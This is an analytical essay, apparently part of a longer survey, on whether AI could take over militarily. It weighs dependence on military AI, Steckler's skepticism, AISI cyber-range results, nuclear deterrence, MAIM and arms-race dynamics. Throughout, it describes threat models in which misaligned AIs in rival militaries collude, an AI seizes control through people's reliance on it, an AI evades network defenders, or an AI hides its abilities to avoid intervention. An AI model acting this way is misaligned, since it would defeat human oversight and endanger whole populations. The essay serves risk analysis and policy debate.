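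Cotra's larger worry is that companies will probably train all these military systems in broadly similar ways. Suppose the AIs that run the American and Chinese armed forces each have a 20% chance of being misaligned. The chance that both are misaligned is only 4% if the causes are unrelated, but it could be as high as 20% if the same flaw in training would affect both. Two misaligned systems might then cooperate against both governments, even if they had different goals.

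This happens in the ending of *AI 2027* in which humanity dies out. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design Consensus-1, and the two governments accept it because they believe it will enforce peace between them. The governments think they have ended an arms race, but the AIs have made a deal with each other. The story assumes that both AIs are disloyal and that each can safely learn this about the other. If an AI proposed a conspiracy to a loyal counterpart, the rival government would have a very good reason to expose it.

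Cotra also fears AI loyal to the company behind it, and writes that a government relying on such AI would in effect consist of foreign double agents. She suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and having outside inspectors check that they do. Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries* makes a similar point about countries that have no leading AI company. A military that uses another country's AI is replacing its management team with foreign software. Such a country could lose much of its independence without any AI seeking power.

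### What "acting alone" would then mean

An AI that gained control through people's reliance on it would hardly be acting alone, because people would help at every stage. They would buy the systems, connect them to one another and lay off the staff who used to do the work.

People who come to rely on an AI consent to each expansion of its role, but never to its taking control. Similarly, an elderly man might let a helper pay his bills from one account, later give her access to his savings, and finally sign a power of attorney. He agreed to each of these things, but if she empties the accounts, she has still stolen from him. An AI that gained control this way would act unilaterally only at the end, when it stopped doing what people had put it there to do.

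A takeover through reliance on AI may not involve a single agent. Christiano's story has many systems with no common plan, and the *AI 2027* ending has two that serve rival states. An argument that no AI could get far enough ahead to overpower the rest therefore doesn't rule out this kind of takeover. An AI that its owners had put in charge of their armed forces would also not need to seek military superiority over them.

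### Steckler's objection

Jake Steckler, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, thinks people who describe this scenario underestimate how hard it is to seize what he calls hard power. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he agrees that agents escaping from test environments and hacking companies are a serious concern, but he doubts that they are the first stage of a military takeover.

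Steckler names three preconditions for an AI takeover. The AI would have to want to take over, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to give it the power to do so. To defeat or deter armed forces, it would need to take control of existing weapons, make its own, persuade or frighten the forces into standing down, or combine these. Steckler assumes the first condition for the sake of argument and focuses on the other two.

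The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad in some 80 countries and territories. People operate and guard most of its aircraft, ships and tanks, which generally have no internet connection. As a company commander, one of hundreds, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most drones that armies describe as "AI-enabled" also have a human pilot and use narrow software instead of a general-purpose model, and somebody has to switch them on or launch them.

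An AI could therefore take over such a force only after the military had replaced much of this equipment with machines that are still theoretical. Steckler gives examples of how slowly the American military replaces equipment. Some cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still arguing about it decades later.

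An AI that tried to build its own weapons would first have to create a new industry, and the delay would give people more time to notice the danger.

Steckler admits that no single obstacle is insurmountable, which he thinks is why people easily dismiss each one as something a superintelligence would overcome. To take over, an AI would have to overcome enough of them together, and he concludes that the worst scenarios are improbable by default. He also worries that talk of takeover will put off the officials whose help is needed. Poorly controlled military AI could do great damage long before any AI took over, and many of the remedies for the two problems are the same.

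### Eight barriers to military AI

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in August, gives much more detail. Steckler wrote both, so the study adds evidence for his view but is not a second opinion. It draws on his service and on interviews with officials, engineers and Ukrainian soldiers, and its main case is autonomous drones. Steckler also asks which barriers would survive a total war against an equally strong opponent.

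| Barrier | An example from the study | Likely effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Even Waymo's driverless cars need remote workers to help in difficult situations. | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain. |
| Cultural inertia | The Army spent a decade treating drones as accessories to helicopters. | Resistance continues at first, then gives way. |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds. | Procedures become much faster. |
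| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring a drone it no longer wanted. | Opposition is among the first things to go. |
| Industrial challenges | American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths. | Output rises, but some parts remain unavailable. |
| Testing requirements | An unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013, and the Navy cleared it for operations in 2019. | Testing speeds up, but commanders still want a minimum of reliability. |
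| Integration | A warship captain put off installing AI software during a conflict in 2024, unsure about using it in combat. | Fitting new systems together stays difficult. |
| Human oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force. | Approval gets faster, but leaders are unlikely to give it up soon. |

Steckler adds that the Army needed twelve years to settle on a new fitness test.

The examples are convincing about machines that have to move around a battlefield, but he chose drones partly because they are among the hardest cases, and he expects software to spread more easily, as it already has. The Pentagon's Maven system helps officers identify targets. An official cited in the study said that older AI had raised Maven's output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. According to the defence website War on the Rocks, the Pentagon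 has also spent 18 months removing obstacles to AI, but adoption will stay confined to a few offices without more trained people and infrastructure. Dependence is probably a greater concern in planning and intelligence work than in drones.

Slowness also weakens Steckler's argument in one way. The Army kept pairing one type of drone with its helicopters until 2025, although units had begun to leave the drones behind when they went to war. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing its end. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report that something isn't working. An organisation like this would take a long time to become dependent on AI, but as the floppy disks also suggest, it might then take just as long to admit a mistake and go back.

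### Ability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. A brilliant system connected to nothing has hardly any power. They think people can decide how much power to give an AI, and that it will have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusts it with serious decisions. They expect that a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it was running anything important.

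The 2026 war with Iran shows that even a state with all the weapons it wants can fail to make an opponent give in. With Maven's help, American forces found targets fifty times as fast and struck more than 13,000 of them in 38 days, but Iran did not give in. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that strategic air power failed once again, even with AI.

But Christiano and Cotra worry about how much power people will hand over, which the distinction between ability and power doesn't settle. The safeguard that Narayanan and Kapoor describe works well against an incompetent system, because it fails its trials. It works less well against a system that has learned to score highly without doing what people want, or one that behaves well because it is being tested. The Pentagon has meanwhile made its trials less demanding to run. In May 2025 it ordered cuts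 of nearly 74% to the staff of its weapons-testing office and 80% to the budget.

### Whether the improbable steps are independent

Steckler's argument about compounding is strongest if the steps are largely independent. If a takeover needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

Now suppose they share a cause. There is a 30% chance that the world enters a period of intense rivalry and rapid progress in which each step has a 90% chance, and a 70% chance that it does not, in which case each step has a one-in-three chance. Each step taken separately still has a probability of about 50%. The chance of all five is now

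0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × (1/3)^5 ≈ 0.18

That is nearly six times as high, even though each step looks just as likely as before. The numbers are invented, but some dependence of this kind is hard to deny. A frightening arms race would make governments buy more military AI, test it less and worry less about human approval. More capable AI would also speed up several steps.

Steckler's list reads most naturally as a series of obstacles that a hostile AI has to overcome, but if people come to depend on AI, companies and ministries would remove many of those obstacles for their own reasons. Correlation between the steps can also make takeover less likely, since a serious accident that made the public distrust military AI would lower the probability of most steps at once. Steckler may well be right that takeover is improbable in the next few years, but multiplying the probabilities of the steps is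 not enough to establish it.

### Whether competition would speed things up

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects competition to overcome much of the reluctance. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a possible "battlefield singularity", when war becomes too fast and complicated for people to keep up. He thinks the pressure of war may push armed forces to remove people from decisions even if they don't want to.

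A simple calculation shows how two careful governments could both come to rely on AI for military decisions. Suppose a government believes that keeping people in charge of fast decisions makes it ten percentage points more likely to lose a war, and it values defeat at −100. Letting an AI decide would bring a 0.5% chance of losing control of its forces, which it values at −1,000. Keeping people in charge lowers the expected value by 10 and delegating lowers it by 5, so the government delegates, even though it considers loss of control ten times worse than defeat.

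Its rival makes the same calculation. Once both have delegated, neither has a speed advantage. The risk of losing control remains in both countries, and if a failure in either would ruin both, each now faces an expected loss of about 10 with no gain to offset it. They would do better to agree to keep people in charge, provided each could check that the other was doing so. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.5% risk. If both governments thought the risk was above 1%, neither would delegate, so an AI that looked safer in tests than it was could change their decision.

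Real wars give some support to each side. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an unmanned system and now sometimes takes two weeks. One American drone went from contract to combat in less than a year. Yet Ukraine, which has strong reason to automate because it is fighting for its survival, trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the autonomous systems available. Competition can evidently cut paperwork very quickly, but it cannot make machines good enough to replace pilots. Whether such machines remain hard to build depends more on AI progress than on armies.

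### Orders and equipment

Steckler's point about crewed, offline equipment is a good answer to the idea that an AI could simply switch an army off or turn its weapons around. But an AI that supplied most of the information and advice behind an army's orders could have considerable influence over the army without controlling any of its equipment. Heads of government don't need to be able to fly a helicopter to command an army, because other people carry out their orders as long as the orders seem legitimate.

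People could still refuse, as the warship captain did by putting off the software update during a conflict. An AI that worked through the chain of command would need thousands of people to keep believing that the orders came from their own leaders, and its influence could collapse as soon as they stopped. An AI that controlled the equipment itself wouldn't have this weakness. A military with human crews and an AI adviser is therefore much easier to rescue than one with no crews or advisers of its own.

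Formal rules may not determine how much influence an AI adviser has. Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that Steckler calls loose by design. If an AI proposed 5,000 targets a day, a single officer on duty around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each, while a hundred officers working eight-hour shifts would have almost ten minutes. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every target, but the single officer would have far less chance to question the AI's proposals. The AI's influence therefore depends partly on whether the military keeps enough qualified people to disagree with it, which a count of its tanks won't show.

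### What AI can do to a computer network

The clearest recent evidence of AI's digital ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger protections, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

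OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, though the five hours in the title is clearly not typical. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all of them about one time in 20.

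The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, so the results do not show what members of the public could get them to do. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it or responding to the attack. A mistake in the set-up gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. The goal was narrow, and the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. Some of these differences could also make a real network easier to attack, since companies often have outdated equipment.

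Despite these reservations, the progress since April is remarkable, and it would be unwise to assume that a well-designed network can keep such systems out. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says Britain could face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of underinvestment in security. Such attacks could do great physical harm, but AISI's test did not involve operating a power station or commanding an army.

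To keep control, the AI would also have to stay in the systems it had entered. If defenders had a 1% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, it would have a 74% chance of going unnoticed for a month but less than a 3% chance of going unnoticed for a year. Once defenders noticed it, they could shut down the affected systems if they could work without them. An army with crewed vehicles and its own planning staff could do this with some disruption, but one that relied on those systems for everything might have to leave them running.

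Skill at breaking into networks would give an AI much more physical control in a society that relies heavily on AI than it would today. That skill could also lead society to rely on AI more. If only AI can defend a network against AI, each improvement in AI hacking gives governments and companies another reason to depend on AI for defense, whether or not any AI ever tries to take over.

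## Whether nuclear weapons and rival states would prevent dominance

An AI that could break into any network and plan better than any general would still face nine states with nuclear weapons. A decisive strategic advantage has to be large enough for complete world domination, and it is very hard to dominate a country that can destroy its attacker's cities. Anyone attempting it would have to remove the nuclear threat, persuade the country not to use its weapons, or be indifferent to the destruction.

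### What a first strike leaves behind

Second-strike capability is a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after another state attacks it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider it a central reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Whichever side attacked could expect the other to destroy it in return.

China has about 600 nuclear warheads, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. A first strike that destroyed 95% of them would leave

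600 × (1 − 0.95) = 30

This would be a triumph by ordinary military standards, but the attacker could still lose up to 30 cities. The table repeats the calculation for other arsenals, using estimates from *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Arsenal | Warheads | Left if 95% are destroyed | Left if 99% are destroyed | Left if 99.9% are destroyed |
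|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | about 60 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| China | about 600 | 30 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Russia | roughly 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| All nine nuclear states | about 9,745 | 487 | 97 | 10 |

An AI that opposed every government would face all the nuclear arsenals totaled in the bottom row, whereas a state with global ambitions would not have to face its own.

The table counts stored warheads as well as those ready for use. SIPRI thinks China keeps at most a small number on missiles in peacetime, so China could not launch all the survivors immediately. The results are also averages. Many warheads may share one submarine or base, and so be destroyed or survive together. In the extreme case, a strike that is 95% effective on average would destroy every warhead 19 times in 20 and none the other time, and the attacker would not know which to expect.

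Whether 30 warheads are enough to deter an attack is a political question. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, that most academics in the field think even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do such terrible damage that "winning" would mean nothing. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Someone who holds that view might be more tempted by an almost perfect strike, but would still have to accept losing the two cities.

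Small arsenals have so far protected weak countries from much stronger ones. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet they have little success in making it do things it strongly opposes. In his view, contests between nuclear powers depend less on a balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war.

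### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. No other country in modern times has come as close to a decisive strategic advantage, and both sides of the argument about AI dominance cite this period.

America's early nuclear advantage was smaller than it may look now. According to declassified figures, the United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. These could have killed an enormous number of people, but the United States could not have used them to occupy a country with the largest army in Europe. They also did not deter the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe during these years or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

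American leaders also held back because they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, Winter-Levy says, and because they did not want to start another war or have the world see them as the aggressor. In the early 1960s, the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It did not do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

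Sceptics think the case shows that a technological lead does not automatically bring political control. Winter-Levy adds the examples of Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had unquestioned technological superiority but was defeated and could not impose its preferences. He thinks the term "decisive strategic advantage" groups together several things that history shows can occur separately.

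People who expect an AI to dominate can answer that the United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to dominate because it had too few bombs and moral scruples about using them. A superintelligence might have enough weapons and no such scruples, and if it meant to rule, it would not give a competitor four years to catch up. Bostrom's point that human restraints need not apply to a machine is strongest here, because public opinion and the fear of looking like an aggressor did so much to restrain the United States.

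The US nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a state may choose not to exploit a large lead. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone has a decisive advantage, because the United States probably never had one. It also shows how quickly a lead can disappear if the leader lets its rivals do their own research.

### Whether superintelligence could overcome deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". In other passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he writes that a lead of months could be enough and that older armed forces would be hopelessly outclassed within years. He suggests, for example, that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile an opponent had.

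Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would use this advantage to offer China a deal rather than to conquer anyone. Once it was clear that the Americans would win, they would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules to stop the technology from spreading. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) shares the concern that a large lead in AI could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. A successful first strike could then begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

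Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that an attacker would need to be almost certain of destroying everything at once, which is an extraordinarily demanding standard. Suppose each of 600 warheads independently has a 99.9% chance of being destroyed. The chance that none survives is 0.999^600, or about 55%. To raise it to 99%, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 60,000 for each warhead. Real failures would not be independent, since warheads share equipment and defences, but this can also mean that a single mistake leaves many warheads intact.

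Nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real target, because the rehearsal would look like the beginning of a war. Opponents would also keep changing their defences. Winter-Levy points out that some of the most useful changes are simple and cheap, so a country could protect itself without AI as good as its rival's. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe this and be confident enough to risk the country on an untested attack.

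Defending against the surviving missiles would also be difficult. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but would not stop Russia's. Aschenbrenner's robot factories might make such a system far cheaper, but they would have to be built first, and other states could see an industrial build-up of that size and respond before it was finished.

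Winter-Levy and Lalwani acknowledge that a very fast takeoff is the main difficulty for this reply. The outcome depends on whether one state's advantage grows faster than others can adapt. If an advantage took six months to develop and rivals needed 18 months to respond, they would be vulnerable for a year. The leading state might not be able to use that year, because its own government and armed forces also need time to test new technology and learn to trust it. If that took two years, the opportunity would have passed. An AI acting for itself would not need to convince a government or armed forces, so it would not face this delay.

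Other scholars disagree about how far present knowledge can settle the question. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to disarm a nuclear power. They also cite Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who credit superintelligence with powers traditionally attributed to gods. On that view, human speculation about what it could do is nearly worthless. Deudney and Singh's position is hard to refute, but it gives no more reason to expect success than failure. Winter-Levy and Lalwani at least identify what an attacker would have to achieve, and the standard is so high that anyone who expects a machine to meet it should explain why.

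A state might also gain a great deal without overcoming nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at one state's mercy, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let that state subdue rivals in most matters even though their nuclear weapons still worked. Subnuclear dominance seems more attainable, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition. Winter-Levy thinks a nuclear-armed state would still refuse to give in on whatever it cared about most, as such states usually have when faced with economic sanctions or cyberattacks.

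### Sabotage before anyone wins

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to intervene long before a rival has a decisive advantage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence is alarming because the rival would either keep control of its AI and might be able to dictate to everyone else, or lose control and put everyone in danger.

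A threatened state would therefore disable its rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues list its options in order of severity, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. A state that expected this response would have little reason to seek dominance through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers.

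They use the idea to argue against the proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily see the huge facility it would need, and China would not wait for it to succeed. Burying the computers deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still reach the computers.

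Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep the standoff from becoming a war. States could make clear in advance how they would respond to different provocations, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They could also agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

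Rendall and colleagues, drawing on several critics of the scheme, doubt that states would behave this way. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing one would mean attacking a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, since the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. An obvious intelligence explosion in a rival's laboratories would make an attack much more likely.

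Sabotage is also a much smaller penalty than nuclear retaliation, which weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a government values dominance at 100, not trying for it at 0, and having a rival disable its project at −10. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10/110, or about 9%. If failure instead meant nuclear destruction, valued at −10,000, the chance would have to be above 99%. Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even when the retaliation is unlikely to succeed, because the possible loss is so great. Sabotage by itself takes away only the project, which the owner may be able to rebuild. To deter a determined government, sabotage would have to be very reliable, or the government would have to fear something worse would follow.

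That makes the scheme less stable than its name suggests. Repeated delays could still matter a great deal, because they would give rivals time to catch up and make it harder for any project to turn a few months' lead into dominance.

### Why the reasons for racing are also reasons not to

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. It argues that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous under these assumptions, whereas many people conclude from the military advantage that their own country must build it first.

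Well-informed rivals would understand that the project threatened their existence, so they would have reason to attack it before it was finished. The leading state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was happening, if it could hide an enormous project, or if the rivals thought they might win the race themselves, in which case the leader could not count on winning.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to the state that lost control of it, though they take no position on how likely that loss of control is. The military advantage from such an AI would probably be decisive only if its abilities grew very quickly, because rivals could keep up with slow growth. Fast growth would also leave people the least time to find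 and correct mistakes.

Finally, whoever controlled the AI could become too powerful for the country's own institutions to restrain, so a democracy might lose its freedom even if it defeated its enemies abroad. If a state had a 70% chance of getting past each of these three dangers, its chance of getting past them all would be 0.7^3, or about 34%. The percentages are invented, but they show how a state that expects to win the technical race could still expect to lose overall.

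Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the race between states to a trust dilemma instead of the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein used for humans and AIs. In a trust dilemma, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is better for a state than racing alone.

| What happens | Value to a state in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to a state in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
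| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both states race | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma with these numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could prevent a race in the trust dilemma by showing each side that the other had not started one.

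This is a strong reply to anyone who argues for a race on the grounds that superintelligence would be all-powerful. It does not work against a government that expects a useful but limited advantage. Such a government might think it was in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also assumed that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in late 2026, when the leading companies sell AI models to the public and use similar models to speed up their own research.

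Rendall and colleagues group the dangers slightly differently in their paper of October 2026. They think a state that races could be overtaken by a rival, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but AI could make them worse. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each of two rivals might believe it would win a war. Even mistaken fears of a disarming first strike could make leaders quicker to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. A weaker state might also let machines make launch decisions to make sure it could retaliate.

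Fear of losing could make people tolerate risks they would otherwise reject. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton thought that a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere was the most anyone should accept. Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite this limit, worry that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, which would be more than 30,000 times higher.

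According to Rendall and colleagues, China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, and the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They warn that American talk of a race could start one. They recommend joint research on AI safety, partly because it could succeed even if the countries agreed on nothing more ambitious, and it would make it more likely that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.

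### Threatening an AI

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening something the opponent values. Governments want their people and cities to survive, and their leaders usually want to survive too. A misaligned AI might not care about any of them. That would give it a great advantage in a nuclear standoff, because it could accept losses that no government would.

A powerful AI would still need computers, electricity, spare parts and a supply of chips, all of which people could destroy. While it relied on people to provide these, a nuclear war would be a disaster for it too, even if it did not value human life. Deterrence would weaken as the AI gained machines that could maintain themselves, and an AI with copies in many countries would be harder to threaten than one in a single data centre. A nuclear deterrent might therefore work quite well against an AI that had long-term goals and depended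 on people, but hardly at all against a self-sufficient one.

Deterrence also requires a way to retaliate against the attacker itself. If an AI running on American computers attacked China, Chinese retaliation would fall on Americans, who might be fighting the same AI. China would then be killing its potential allies, and might leave the AI's copies elsewhere untouched. China might not even know that an AI was responsible, and could blame the American government. Automatic retaliation would make such mistakes worse. Winter-Levy mentions a Soviet system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if its data indicated that an attack had destroyed the country's leaders. Such a system deters a rival government by making retaliation against it more certain, but that would not deter an AI that did not care what happened to that government.

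People would usually have better options against an AI in their own country than against a foreign army, because they could turn off its computers or cut the power without using a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could prevent this by copying itself elsewhere or persuading people to leave it running, so the best time to stop it would be before it became superintelligent. The need to stop it early strengthens the case for states to watch one another's projects, but it also gives an AI that expects them to intervene a reason to hide its abilities or act early.

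Nuclear deterrence also assumes that the forces on each side are controlled separately. Cotra's worry that misaligned AIs running the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate is especially serious for deterrence, because a country with a working arsenal could still be unable to retaliate if the systems it relied on to recognise an attack were working with the attacker.

### Why a government can restrain a company

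A company is a useful comparison because it might have very powerful AI without having an army. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, Stefan Torges estimates a chance of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led only by the head of an AI company make up about eight percentage points of that total. Torges keeps that figure low mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and would have the means to intervene.

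A government can send inspectors, arrest executives or take over a data centre without risking the destruction of its own cities, which makes these powers much more usable than nuclear weapons. Many of them would also work against an AI inside the company, although police cannot arrest an AI, and it might hide its intentions better than an executive could. These powers would be less useful if the government already depended on the company's AI for its defence.

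Torges assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend, so the estimates do not cover a misaligned AI taking over. They are mostly gut estimates, with wide ranges. One of the most important is a 70% chance that some country will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Torges treats it as affecting nearly all the routes in the same way, so lowering it to 20% would reduce the total from 23% to about 7% (0.23 × 0.2/0.7). The disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Winter-Levy could therefore change the result by a factor of about three.

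Most of the risk in Torges's estimates comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two that contribute most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. The government is then no longer an obstacle, and foreign states face a country's resources instead of a company's. An AI that gained a government's protection in the same way would be safer from the local police, but it would face the nuclear weapons of that government's rivals.
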